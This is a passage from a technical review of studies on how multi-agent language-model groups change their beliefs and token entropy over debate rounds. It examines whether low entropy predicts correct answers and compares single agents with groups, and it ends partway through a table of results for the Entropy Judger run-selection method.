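The first correction moves the agent's belief toward its neighbours' beliefs with strength α, and the second moves it toward the agent's anchor with strength βᵢ. Without the second correction, this is the DeGroot model. If an anchor lies outside the initial range of beliefs, it can move the agent's belief outside that range.

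The anchor model has so many free parameters that it naturally fits the data it was built on better than plain averaging does, so the better test is a repetition not used in the fitting. On that repetition, it explained 44% of the variation in Llama's step-by-step changes, while averaging explained 5%. For Qwen, the anchors did not improve predictions on average (8% against 10%). For gpt-oss, they made predictions far worse than guessing the average change. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result rests on one language model, and that they inferred the anchors from the agents' outputs without finding anything that corresponds to them inside the model.

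Moving beyond the initial range also doesn't imply moving closer to the truth. Llama moved the most of the three models and was the least accurate. It ranked the correct disease first at the end of 43% of its runs, compared with 57% for each of the others.

An anchor is only one possible explanation. Agents that count votes also often leave the initial range. In the example with (3, 2), all three start at 0.6 and have a 65% chance of ending higher after one round. Llama's agents may have treated a neighbour's agreement as fresh evidence, or they may have become more emphatic because someone asked again. All 90 runs included a neighbour, so the data cannot separate these possibilities. A run without a neighbour would help, because an anchored agent should still drift towards its anchor, while an agent that only averages its neighbours' beliefs should stay where it is.

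## Token entropy from one round to the next

Token entropy can be measured directly in open models, unlike the beliefs that the counting and averaging models describe. Zhao and colleagues recorded it for whole groups of agents and found that it fell from the first round to the second in about nine cases out of ten, mostly without any improvement in the answer. It is hard to say how much of this fall comes from what the agents told one another. Some of it may occur because text is easier for a model to predict when it has just processed something similar.

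### From single tokens to a whole group

The experiments used five open models: Llama 3.2-3B, Llama 3.1-8B, and three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters). The questions came from six benchmarks of grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), Python programming (HumanEval) and multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU). Each model worked alone and in four group designs: chain, star, debate and hybrid. All agents in a group were copies of the same model, and every design had two rounds by default. Zhao and colleagues left out debate on the programming problems because a majority vote rarely works for code.

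The agents' jobs differ a lot from one system to another. In the chain, the planner is not allowed to do any calculations, and the solver has to follow the plan. In the star and the hybrid, one worker solves the problem mathematically, one explains its "scientific reasoning" and one writes a Python function, even if the question is an ordinary word problem. The three debate agents have no special roles.

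For every token, Zhao and colleagues logged the entropy of the full next-token distribution, including the tokens of the long "thinking" text that Qwen3 models write before their answer. They then combined these values at three levels:

- **Agent:** the sum over all the tokens that one agent writes in one round, along with the average, the maximum and measures of spread.
- **Round:** the sum over all agents in that round.
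- **Sample:** the sum over all rounds, where a sample is one question answered by one group.

Suppose three agents write 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens in round 1, with average entropies of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08 per token. Their totals are 40, 30 and 80, so the round total is 150. In round 2 they write 300, 300 and 400 tokens at 0.05 each, for a round total of 50 and a sample total of 200. The average per token falls by a third, from 0.075 to 0.05, but the round total falls by two thirds because the agents also write half as many tokens.

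These averages are realistic. On MATH500, the star built from Qwen3-4B had an average entropy of 0.075 per token. If the logarithms are natural, that is about the entropy of a 98.5/1.5 split between two tokens, so most tokens must be close to certain. The level also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting chosen by the developer that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. When Zhao and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.8, the star's entropy rose from 0.048 to 0.101, while the average accuracy of the group designs stayed between 73.5% and 74.0%. Absolute entropy is therefore not very informative on its own, but comparing rounds at a fixed temperature avoids this problem.

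This measurement requires more than the 20 most likely tokens, which is the most that closed models typically return. Suppose those 20 hold 99% of the probability. The missing 1% adds 0.07 bits of entropy if it all belongs to one token, but 0.20 bits if it is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens. The 0.13-bit difference is larger than the star's average of about 0.11 bits per token. A company can also change a closed model without notice, in which case nobody can repeat the measurement.

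### One drop, then a plateau

Entropy fell between rounds 1 and 2 in 89.5% of samples overall, ranging from 79% in the chain to 97% in the hybrid. This drop is unsurprising, because agents in the counting model also become more certain on average, with no expected gain in correctness.

Zhao and colleagues also ran Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B for five rounds on MATH500 and AIME 2025. The average, maximum and total entropy all dropped sharply from round 1 to round 2 and then stayed nearly flat through round 5.

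The orchestrator's change of role is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in entropy in round 2. In a two-round star or hybrid, the orchestrator switches in round 2 from commenting to giving the final answer, and an answer that mostly repeats a worker's result should be easy to predict. But in a five-round run, the orchestrator doesn't switch until round 5, and entropy still dropped in round 2.

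To see which rounds matter, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from 494 measurements whether the group's final answer was right, then ranked the measurements by how much the classifiers relied on them. The highest total entropy of any agent in round 1 ranked second. No measurement from round 3 or 4 made the top 20, and only one from round 5 did. They conclude from this that rounds after the second add no predictive information.

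That conclusion is reasonable if it means that later rounds add little new information, but entropy in round 3 may still be related to correctness. If an agent's entropy is almost the same in rounds 2 and 3, a classifier that already has the round 2 value gains almost nothing from the round 3 value, even if either would predict correctness equally well alone. A plateau in entropy would produce this ranking by itself. The five-round runs also cover only two small models and one subject.

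### Separating roles from messages

Putting a model into a group changes its prompt as well as what it reads. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues compared the entropy per token in three conditions: a single agent, the group in round 1 and the group in round 2. They had 35,660 pairs of single-agent and group samples. The difference between the group's second round and the single agent is the sum of two parts:

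H(round 2) − H(alone) = [H(round 1) − H(alone)] + [H(round 2) − H(round 1)]

If the single agent's token entropy averages 0.07 and the group's averages 0.08 in round 1 and 0.05 in round 2, the overall fall of 0.02 is a rise of 0.01 followed by a fall of 0.03. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change up to round 1 to the role prompts and the change after it to the agents' interaction. They use the equation to divide up the total change, not to prove cause, since the roles also determine where the interaction starts.

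Entropy in round 1 differed significantly from the single agent's in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, where chance alone would produce one or two. Entropy rose by only 0.010 on average because large shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out. On MMLU, it rose by 0.72 standard deviations for Llama 3.1-8B and fell by 1.06 for Qwen3-8B.

The 35,660 pairs are not all independent. The total matches exactly if each of the five models answered 1,824 questions alone and in every group design, except for debate on the 164 programming problems. Each single-agent answer would then appear in up to four pairs, and counting those pairs as independent makes small differences look more significant than they are. The large shifts on MMLU would remain significant after correcting for this.

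A bigger problem is that Zhao and colleagues describe round 1 as the stage before any messages, which doesn't match their group designs. In the chain, the solver has already read the plan. In the debate and the hybrid, later agents read what earlier ones wrote in the same round, and in the star, the orchestrator reads all the workers' output. Only the star's workers and the first agent in each of the other designs complete round 1 without reading another agent's output. The result in 23 of 30 combinations shows that working in a group changes entropy by the end of round 1, but it doesn't show that role prompts alone do.

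Even when agents exchange no messages, their roles change the kind of text they write. A Python function or a plan without calculations may have different token entropy from a worked solution, even if the model's confidence in the answer is the same. *The Confident Liar* (2026) reports that in the middle of a debate response, a "Constructor" agent gave its tokens a probability about 0.05 higher than an "Auditor" agent did. Both agents began with high confidence, which dropped within the first 50 tokens and then levelled off. Even the average per token therefore depends on length, because the confident opening makes up more of a short response than of a long one.

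### Lower entropy without a better answer

Zhao and colleagues then sorted the samples by whether entropy fell and whether accuracy improved. Entropy fell and accuracy improved in 6.2% of samples, which they label "genuine improvement". In 83.4%, entropy fell and accuracy stayed the same or got worse. They label these "possible anchoring", though they omit "possible" on their project page. The label means that the agents may have copied or settled on early answers without reasoning further.

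The label "possible anchoring" is too broad because it includes every sample where entropy fell and the answer was right both before and after. Such an answer cannot improve, however carefully the agents check it. These samples must be common on GSM8K, where the groups averaged 82% accuracy. If about 6% of the samples improved, roughly three quarters were right both before and after. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the category includes right answers that stayed right, and they call wrong answers that stayed wrong the main failure mode, but they don't say how many samples there are of each kind.

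It is also unclear what "before" means. The text describes the accuracy change as running from round 1 to round 2, but the figure caption defines it as the group's accuracy minus the single agent's. The single agent seems the more likely baseline, because the star and the hybrid have no group answer in round 1, when their orchestrators only give feedback.

With that baseline, some of the 6.2% counted as "genuine improvement" must be luck rather than answers that the agents' messages corrected. A model that samples its tokens at random can get a question right in one run and wrong in another. If it gets a question right half the time and working in a group makes no difference, the single agent will be wrong and the group right in a quarter of cases, and the reverse will happen in another quarter.

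All four group designs were less accurate than the single agent, by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points and by about 2.5 points on average. If 6.2% of samples improved and average accuracy fell by 2.5 points, roughly 9% must have got worse. In the remaining 85% or so, the single agent and the group were both right or both wrong. The 83.4% therefore consists mostly of answers whose correctness didn't change, including some that the single agent had already got right.

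The share of improved samples also varied by model, from 2.9% for Qwen3-8B to 10.1% for Llama 3.2-3B. Zhao and colleagues see this as a difference between model families. A simpler explanation is that models that make fewer mistakes on their own leave fewer for the group to fix.

### Rereading makes text easier to predict

Anchoring concerns how agents choose their answers, but entropy can also fall because language models copy earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes components, called induction heads, that do this. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely. If a peer has written "175 − 35 = 140" and the agent now writes "175 − 35 =", the model can predict "140" from the peer's message without doing the subtraction.

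In the Pythia family of open models, *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) finds that as a passage repeats, the probability of each token rises and entropy drops, both faster in larger models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons that raise entropy during repetition and so seem to limit a model's confidence. When the researchers held these neurons at their average activity from the first occurrence of the text, entropy fell by up to 70%.

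Agents rarely repeat a peer's solution word for word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meaning, and models use the latter for tasks such as translation. An agent's next tokens may therefore also be easier to predict when it restates a peer's argument in its own words.

Suppose an agent's first reply has an average token entropy of 0.10. In its second reply, half the tokens copy a peer's solution and have an entropy of 0.01, while the rest stay at 0.10. The average falls to 0.055, a drop of 45%, even if the agent is no surer of the final answer than before. A wrong solution would lower entropy just as much, since it is equally easy to copy.

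Some of Zhao and colleagues' observations fit this explanation. In their example transcripts, the entropy of Llama 3.2-3B often dropped to nearly zero in round 2, and they describe Llama models as reusing other agents' answers without checking them. But the transcripts cover only one question per benchmark. Zhao and colleagues argue that copying alone doesn't explain the falling entropy, because the share of samples in which entropy falls differs between group designs. This argument is weak, since the designs also differ in how much finished work each agent can copy and in what it has to write.

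A second-look control, in which a single agent rereads its own solution, would be a better test. If that agent's entropy falls just as much, peers aren't needed to explain the drop. The single agent in these experiments does reread its own work, but the three-way comparison uses only one entropy value for it and so cannot show this change. Batra and colleagues used such a control for votes. They found that 94–99% of groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by round twelve of a debate, compared with about 36% when agents reflected without peers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also compares debate with isolated self-correction. For token entropy, researchers could also give agents a wrong solution to read, or measure entropy only where the agent departs from what it has read.

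### Doubt within agents and disagreement between them

Another way around the problem is to ignore the wording and look only at final answers. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, draw several responses from each agent in every round and count how often each answer appears. They then split the pooled entropy of these answers into disagreement between agents and average entropy within agents.

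Qiao and colleagues call the disagreement between agents "epistemic uncertainty", because agents might resolve it by exchanging information. They call the uncertainty within each agent "aleatoric uncertainty", which usually means randomness that no further information can remove. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so here the term means that an agent's answers vary from one attempt to the next, perhaps because a peer's message confused it. They treat these interpretations only as practical labels.

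The main experiment used two agents and five rounds of debate on problems from the MATH dataset. The agents were drawn from seven models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama families, and each pair used either the same model twice or two different models. The agents first answered without seeing each other's work. Each agent then saw both solutions without names and was prompted to decide which was right and summarise it, or to write a new solution if both were wrong. There was no final vote, so the accuracy figures describe individual agents.

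Disagreement between the agents generally fell over the rounds, whether or not accuracy improved. Within-agent entropy, by contrast, stayed low or fell in successful debates but stayed high or rose in unsuccessful ones, which often involved Llama models. Mixed pairs began with more disagreement than identical pairs, which gave them more to learn from each other but didn't guarantee that they would.

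Part of the link between within-agent entropy and success is arithmetic. An agent that gives the right answer in 15 of 16 attempts has at most 0.34 bits of entropy, so an agent that becomes very accurate must also become consistent. The link alone doesn't show that controlling entropy makes a debate succeed.

The number of samples is also a concern. Qiao and colleagues report five per agent in the main text but 16 in the appendix. Suppose two identical agents are each evenly split between two answers. Their true disagreement is zero, but the method would measure an average of 0.09 bits with five samples per agent and about 0.02 with 16. This false disagreement disappears as agents settle on one answer, so some of the measured decline may be due to sampling error.

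The paper also gives two different accounts of how the sampling works after the first round. The main text describes repeated responses from an agent that has read the same messages each time, while a passage in the appendix describes 16 parallel debates in which each agent gives one response per round. If the appendix is correct, within-agent entropy could come from confident agents whose debates ended differently, rather than from hesitant agents. Suppose both agents settle on A in eight of the debates and on B in the other eight. They agree in every debate and may be completely certain, but each agent's combined answers are half A and half B, so the method reports zero disagreement and one bit of within-agent entropy.

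The largest gains came from mixed pairs. When Qwen2.5-3B debated with the stronger Qwen3-4B, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.8% to 54.8%. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.3%, while Qwen3-4B stayed at about 90.4%. We would expect this if the weaker agent often adopted the stronger one's answers, in which case a developer could do as well by using the stronger model alone.

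Qiao and colleagues also trained the two models to debate. The training gave less weight to responses whose tokens had low probability and rewarded messages that made the other agent more accurate. The weaker agent reached 66.5% after the debate, compared with 60.2% when the researchers trained each model separately. Within-agent entropy fell over the rounds after training, but this is weak support for the theory behind the method because the training favours confident responses.

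| | Zhao and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Entropy of each next token | Entropy of sampled final answers |
| Agents | 3 or 4, all the same model | 2, same or different models |
| Tasks | Mathematics, code, knowledge | Mathematics |
| Change over rounds | Usually one sharp fall, then a plateau | Disagreement falls, within-agent entropy falls or rises |

The results in the table are compatible, because an agent can write more predictable text while its final answer still varies between attempts. Findings on token entropy itself conflict more directly. Zhao and colleagues usually found that it fell over the rounds, but Qiao and colleagues found that it rose noticeably, along with accuracy, in a debate between two copies of Qwen2.5-3B. The copying effect should have been strong in that debate, since the prompt asked agents to summarise a correct solution they had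 read. Some other effect must have outweighed it, such as the difficulty of comparing two long solutions. Differences in models and prompts might explain the conflicting findings, but neither group tested this.

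## Does lower entropy mean a better answer?

Token entropy can fall simply because agents copy one another's wording, but low-entropy answers might still be more likely to be right. Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that high entropy causes groups to fail. Their data show a link between entropy and correctness, but the evidence that high entropy causes the failures is much weaker.

### Single agents against groups

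Their headline result is that a single agent outperforms groups in 43.3% of cases, meaning that it had the highest accuracy in 13 of the 30 pairings of a model with a benchmark. In another 13 pairings, it beat at least one group design but not all of them.

These counts should be compared with chance, because the single agent competes with four group designs (three on the programming problems). If all the designs were equally good, the single agent would come first in about 6 of the 30 pairs and beat at least one group in about 24. It actually came first in 13, about twice the number expected by chance, and beat at least one group in 26, hardly more than expected by chance. Ten of the pairs use one of the short AIME exams, where one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

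The single agent calls the model twice, whereas the groups call it six or eight times. Even so, in the 13 pairs that it won, mostly on mathematics and with the smaller models, the single agent beat the average group by 6.28%. A later test with Qwen3-14B gave similar results. The single agent won both AIME exams by roughly one problem each and narrowly lost on GSM8K and HumanEval.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give single agents and groups the same budget of "thinking tokens", the tokens a model writes while reasoning before its final answer. A single agent may use the whole budget, while a group has to divide it among its members. The questions require the model to connect several facts. The models are Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table gives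 average accuracy in percent.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single agent leads at budgets of 500 tokens or more, though at 10,000 tokens the best group design (workers with different roles) is only 0.3 points behind. The groups lead at 100 tokens, but the models hardly reason at that budget, and the lead comes largely from Gemini, whose interface controls the budget only loosely.

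The budgets are also upper limits that the models need not reach. With 1,000 tokens available, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 visible thinking tokens per MuSiQue question when it worked alone and about 530 when it worked in a chain. The chain still got fewer answers right, 28.7% against 33.1%, which strengthens the case for the single agent. However, the experiment equalized only the token limits, not the number of tokens used.

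Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let C be everything in the single agent's context, M the messages that agents write on the basis of C, and Y the right answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Anyone who has C could write M without help, so M cannot contain anything about Y that C lacks. An agent that made perfect use of its context would therefore do at least as well as a group that works from messages.

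Real models are far from ideal readers. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a related result, that messages add no information when every agent starts from the same question, but notes that a limited model can still gain from extra computation. Exchanging messages is one way to do that computation. A mathematics problem already determines its answer, so an ideal reader would have no uncertainty about it. Agents who resolve their doubt by talking could in principle have resolved it by thinking, and the inequality doesn't determine which takes less computation.

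The advantage can also reverse when the context is poor. Tran and Kiela replaced part of the text given to Qwen3-30B with random tokens. The single agent still did better with 30% replaced, but the chain did clearly better with 70% replaced, perhaps because working in steps helped the model filter out the noise.

Many published gains from groups seem to come from comparing the group with a single model that answers only once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat one pass by a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could also draw several samples. Even with stronger models, groups don't always win. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes code along with a proof that it works, splitting each task into subgoals for several agents. The paper reports that this approach beat a single sequential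 agent when both used Gemini 3, but lost when both used GPT-5 or either of two Claude 4.5 models.

### Predicting which answers are right

If groups aren't reliably better, it would help to know when to trust them. Zhao and colleagues collected 245 measurements for each of 44,780 answers. Most describe token entropy, such as the highest value any agent reached in round 1 or the spread between agents. Others cover running time, token count, and how the base model did on the same question in a separate run.

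They then trained two kinds of boosted trees to predict whether each answer was right. A decision tree sorts answers by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether peak entropy is above 2 or whether the reply is longer than 500 tokens. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

To find out what the trees had learned, the researchers used SHAP, a method that calculates how much each measurement moved a prediction away from the average. If the average predicted chance of being right is 60% and one answer gets 40%, SHAP might attribute 15 points of the difference to a high entropy peak and 5 to a long reply. Each measurement's share is the change in the prediction when that measurement is revealed, averaged over every order in which the measurements could be revealed.

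The paper mostly reports a correlation ρ between a measurement's value and its SHAP share. ρ shows how consistently the prediction rises or falls with the measurement, but not by how much. If raising a measurement from its lowest to its highest value lowered the predicted chance of being right from 50.1% to 49.9% in a straight line, its ρ would be −1, even though the measurement hardly matters. Zhao and colleagues give ρ = −0.92 for entropy variance in Qwen groups, which means that more variance lowers the prediction quite consistently. A separate importance score is a better guide to the size of the effect.

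Using measurements from the group's own run, the trees correctly predicted whether the answer was right for 72.6% of Llama answers and 79.1% of Qwen answers. Adding the base model's entropy raised these figures by less than two points each. The best predictor was whether one copy of the base model had already answered the question correctly, and adding it raised the figures to 81.2% and 91.6%.

The trees' accuracy should also be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. Groups got about 82% of GSM8K questions right, so always predicting "right" would score about 82%, and the trees scored between 86% and 88%. On AIME 2025, always predicting "wrong" would score about 75%, and the trees scored 83%. Lopsided outcomes make any classifier look better on very easy and very hard tasks, though Zhao and colleagues suggest that these tasks have more distinctive entropy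 patterns.

Some information may also leak from the training set to the test set. The 44,780 answers come from only 1,824 questions, and the researchers describe a random split that balances right and wrong answers but doesn't keep all the answers to a question in the same set. A classifier could learn in training that a model gets a particular question wrong, and recognise that question in testing by its base-model entropy, which is the same for every group design.

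Still, across models and tasks, groups fail more often when an agent's entropy peaks sharply in round 1. They also fail more often when entropy is high in the tokens of the final answer. A peak can reveal uncertainty that an average hides, because most tokens in a solution are routine. An agent that is unsure which of two formulas to use may have low average entropy and a single high peak where it chooses. Entropy in the answer tokens is a more direct measure of uncertainty about the answer.

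Work on single models also suggests that an overall fall in entropy is a poor guide to correctness. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the size of the total drop had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). However, chains of reasoning in which the entropy of the possible answers fell at every step were right 69% of the time, and the reported odds ratio of 2.5 implies about 47% for the rest. *ERR+* (2026) finds sharper drops in correct solutions to mathematics problems, but it measures entropy over tokens rather than over possible answers, so the two results are not directly comparable.

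### Harder problems and different models

The same amount of entropy can mean different things on different tasks. On MATH500, higher average entropy correlated with correct answers (ρ = 0.63), while high early peaks correlated with failure. On AIME, the strongest predictor of success was the time agents spent reasoning in round 1. Moderate average entropy was again associated with success, while sharp early peaks and large differences between agents in round 2 were associated with failure. This could be because an agent that tries several approaches to a hard problem has to make more real choices than one that immediately commits to a bad approach.

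For GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues call entropy largely uninformative in the paper's appendix, but on their project page they list total entropy in round 1 as a strong predictor (ρ = −0.64).

The claim that moderate entropy is best is also less secure than the finding about peaks. It rests partly on measurements with a positive ρ but a negative average SHAP share. The researchers take this combination as a sign that entropy helps up to a point and then harms, but a steadily rising relationship can also produce it if most answers fall below the reference level.

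Qwen and Llama groups tend to fail in different ways. For Qwen the main warning sign is that entropy varies a lot between agents, and for Llama it is a long final answer with uncertain answer tokens. Zhao and colleagues trace the difference to how the models treat one another's work, and illustrate it with an AIME problem that asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

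(9b + 7) / (b + 7) = 9 − 56 / (b + 7)

b + 7 has to divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which add up to 70.

In a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, the planner solved the whole problem in its thinking text even though its instructions forbade calculation. The solver checked both bases, and the critic and judge each derived the result again, although the judge was instructed to output only the answer. In the chain of Llama 3.2-3B agents, the planner made an algebra mistake and arrived at b = 7, although the problem requires a base above 9. The solver repeated the mistake. The critic wrote "Correct" and then added its own simplification, in which it claimed that every base from 10 to 16 is valid and that these bases add up to 204 (they add up to 91). The judge gave 204 as the answer.

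So Llama's low entropy can come from accepting a peer's work without checking it. But this evidence comes from one problem, run once per model, and the Qwen3 models had a thinking mode in which they could check the work. The difference between Llama and Qwen3 may be due more to training for that mode than to the model family.

A further experiment supports the idea that training matters. The researchers built groups from Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on 8,000 mathematics problems. With this model, the single agent never came first, and the relation between entropy and accuracy changed. Accuracy was highest where the base model's entropy was close to zero, fell as entropy rose, and then partly recovered. High entropy in round 1 still predicted failure, but total entropy in round 2 now correlated weakly and positively with success (ρ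 = 0.27).

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning turns entropy from a sign of confusion into a sign of useful exploration. They may be right, but they compare the trained Qwen2.5-7B with Llama and Qwen3 models, not with Qwen2.5-7B before the training. The model could already have shown the same pattern then.

### Does high entropy cause failure?

So far these are correlations. To support a causal claim, Zhao and colleagues used two algorithms meant to infer causes from observed data. The PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are unrelated when some of the others are held fixed. For example, if round-1 entropy no longer predicts correctness among answers with the same round-2 entropy, PC removes the direct link between round-1 entropy and correctness and leaves only the path through round 2. It infers the direction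 of the remaining links from the pattern of dependencies and, in this study, from the order of events.

PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables. The FCI algorithm drops this assumption and marks pairs that might share a hidden cause. The researchers ran both algorithms on 28 of the measurements plus correctness. Both returned the same three variables as direct causes of correctness: the base model's average token entropy, the group's total entropy in round 1, and the highest entropy among the answer tokens.

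The paper's description of this step has an error somewhere. It reports 58 links from PC, 46 from FCI, and 80 on which the two algorithms agree, but they can't agree on more than 46.

One method for estimating the size of each effect groups answers that looked equally likely to have high entropy, judging by 15 other measurements, and compares the high-entropy and low-entropy answers within each group. The estimates were −0.12 for base-model entropy and −0.31 for peak answer-token entropy. Taken at face value, the second estimate means that an answer with high peak entropy is right 31 percentage points less often than a comparable answer with low peak entropy.

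A hard question can make a model both uncertain and wrong. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Models answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and they show high entropy on 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. Suppose also that entropy is unrelated to accuracy within each half. Low-entropy answers are then right 78% of the time and high-entropy answers 42% of the time. This 36-point gap comes entirely from difficulty. Comparing questions of equal difficulty would remove it, but no measure of difficulty is exact, so some of the gap is likely to remain after any adjustment.

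The objection is nearly decisive for base-model entropy, which the researchers measured in a separate run where the model answered the question alone. The group never saw that run, so its entropy cannot have affected the group's answer. The two runs share only the model and the question, so the −0.12 must reflect how hard the question was for that model. Base-model entropy is therefore a useful warning, but a developer could not get better answers by lowering it.

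The researchers repeated the analysis for single pairs of model and benchmark, and base-model entropy was among the direct causes in most of them. The result therefore doesn't come only from differences between benchmarks. The repeated analysis doesn't account for differences between questions in the same benchmark.

The three robustness checks also fail to rule out an unmeasured common cause such as difficulty. One adds a random variable to the adjustment, another replaces entropy with random numbers, and the last repeats the estimate on 80% of the data. The made-up example above would pass all three, because a random variable contains no information about difficulty, random numbers are unrelated to correctness, and a large random subset has about the same gap as the whole. Zhao and colleagues take the results as confirmation that unmeasured common causes are not a problem, though they acknowledge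 elsewhere that their data are observational and that controlled interventions would give stronger evidence.

Peak answer-token entropy is a more plausible cause because it occurs in the group's own run. If a model gives 60% probability to the right final token and 40% to a wrong one, it will pick the wrong one in 40% of runs. Difficulty could still account for much of the −0.31, but some of it may be causal.

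The evidence on round-1 entropy fits less well with the claim that early uncertainty decides the outcome. The three estimates of its effect were 0.000, −0.007 and +0.056, all close to zero. The researchers explain this by saying that round-1 entropy works through later entropy. But a total effect includes indirect paths, so it would not normally be zero unless the indirect effects cancel out or the adjustment blocks them. For Qwen3-14B, the estimated effect was +0.166, so more entropy in round 1 went with more correct answers. The researchers suggest that the larger model needs some early uncertainty to prompt useful discussion.

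This doesn't rule out that high early entropy contributes to wrong answers. The measure is a total over tokens, so it also grows when agents reason for longer, which helps on hard problems. Any single agent's highest total in round 1 had a negative estimate (−0.239) in an analysis without the base-model measurements. Such different results from such similar quantities show that the estimates depend heavily on what the researchers adjust for.

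The temperature experiment with Qwen3-4B on MATH500 is the closest thing to a controlled test. Token entropy roughly doubled, while the groups' average accuracy barely changed. The single agent's entropy rose by 0.054, and none of the five designs changed significantly in accuracy. If higher entropy in itself seriously harmed answers, doubling it should have lowered accuracy.

However, the test used one model, one benchmark and 100 paired samples per comparison. The paper's simple linear estimate of the effect of base-model entropy, −0.771 per unit, would predict a loss of about 4 points for a rise of 0.054. A sample of 100 could easily miss a loss that small. Temperature also raises entropy by flattening all the model's probabilities without changing the model's knowledge, whereas a hard question creates uncertainty at specific points. The result suggests that overall entropy is mostly a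 symptom rather than a cause, but it leaves open whether removing the uncertainty at a crucial step would help.

The model trained by reinforcement learning has an even stranger estimate, +1.98 for average token entropy. This is the slope of a regression line, so it can exceed 1 even though a change in probability can't. Typical averages are below 0.1, so a more realistic rise of 0.01 would correspond to a change in probability of about 2 percentage points.

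### Low entropy and wrong answers

Even if entropy is only a symptom, a user might treat low entropy as a sign of confidence. Zhao and colleagues tested how well this works by converting average entropy H into a confidence score, 1/(1 + H), and calculating its expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE averaged 0.391 over the 30 model-benchmark pairs, which is poor, and ranged from 0.018 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K to 0.899 for Llama 3.1-8B on AIME 2025.

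The formula for confidence, 1/(1 + H), seems to cause much of this. If H is the average entropy per token, values between 0.05 and 0.10 give confidence scores between 95% and 91%, whatever the question. When confidence barely varies, the ECE mostly measures how often the model is wrong. A constant confidence of 0.9 would give an ECE of about 0.08 on GSM8K and 0.65 on AIME 2025, where the groups' accuracy was 82% and 25%. The reported averages are 0.110 and 0.632. The paper describes the formula as a stand-in and not a true probability, so the finding that calibration gets worse on harder tasks shows little more than that the tasks are harder.

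A more useful figure is the share of all answers that were wrong despite having low (below-median) entropy, which was 14.95% across the reasoning benchmarks. Only half of all answers can be below the median, so about 30% of the low-entropy answers were wrong. Of Qwen3-8B's answers, 7.4% were wrong despite low entropy, compared with 29.7% of Llama 3.2-3B's, so most of the Llama model's low-entropy answers may have been wrong.

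Entropy is an even weaker safeguard when agents use tools. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web searches, files or calculations, 40.77% of all answers had low entropy but were wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe this as nearly half of the low-entropy answers, but a median split puts only half of all answers in the low-entropy group, so the share is about four fifths. Low-entropy answers were still right more often than high-entropy ones. The groups and single agents were right on only about 11% of the questions on average, so low-entropy answers must have been right roughly 18% of the time and high-entropy answers about 4%.

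Part of that difference is probably due to differences between models. The Llama models and the smallest Qwen model got almost nothing right, often because they wrote tool requests that the software could not read. Of 78,295 tool calls, 70.8% failed. In the causal analysis on GAIA, the only direct cause that both algorithms found was the success rate of tool calls in round 1.

*AlphaDiana* (2026) has similar evidence from other agent systems built on Qwen and Gemma models. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether or not the run ended correctly. The copying effect may again be the cause, since a search result also gives an agent text to reuse. Some long wrong runs had low average entropy throughout. The paper computes entropy from only the most likely tokens, so its levels are not comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues.

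FinanceAgent, a benchmark on company filings and market data, gave the most lopsided comparison. With Qwen3-4B, the single agent answered 40% of the questions correctly and the debate group only 2%, although the debate took more than four times as long. All the reported scores are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of about 50 questions, but the gap is far too large to be chance even on a test that small. The gap may have little to do with entropy, though. The debate decides by majority vote and the benchmark requires exact answers, so agents that round a figure differently might fail to form a majority.

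### Choosing among repeated runs

Zhao and colleagues also used their classifier to build the Entropy Judger, which runs the same group several times on a question and picks the run that the boosted trees give the highest probability of being right. This doesn't require the correct answer. They tested it with four models on up to 50 questions from each benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent with three runs per question.

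| Benchmark | Random run | Entropy Judger | Majority vote, as reported | At least one run right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.6 | 91.1 | 31.5 | 94.5 |
| MATH500 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 16.1 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 31.1 | 32.5 | 7.7 | 35.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 23.3 |
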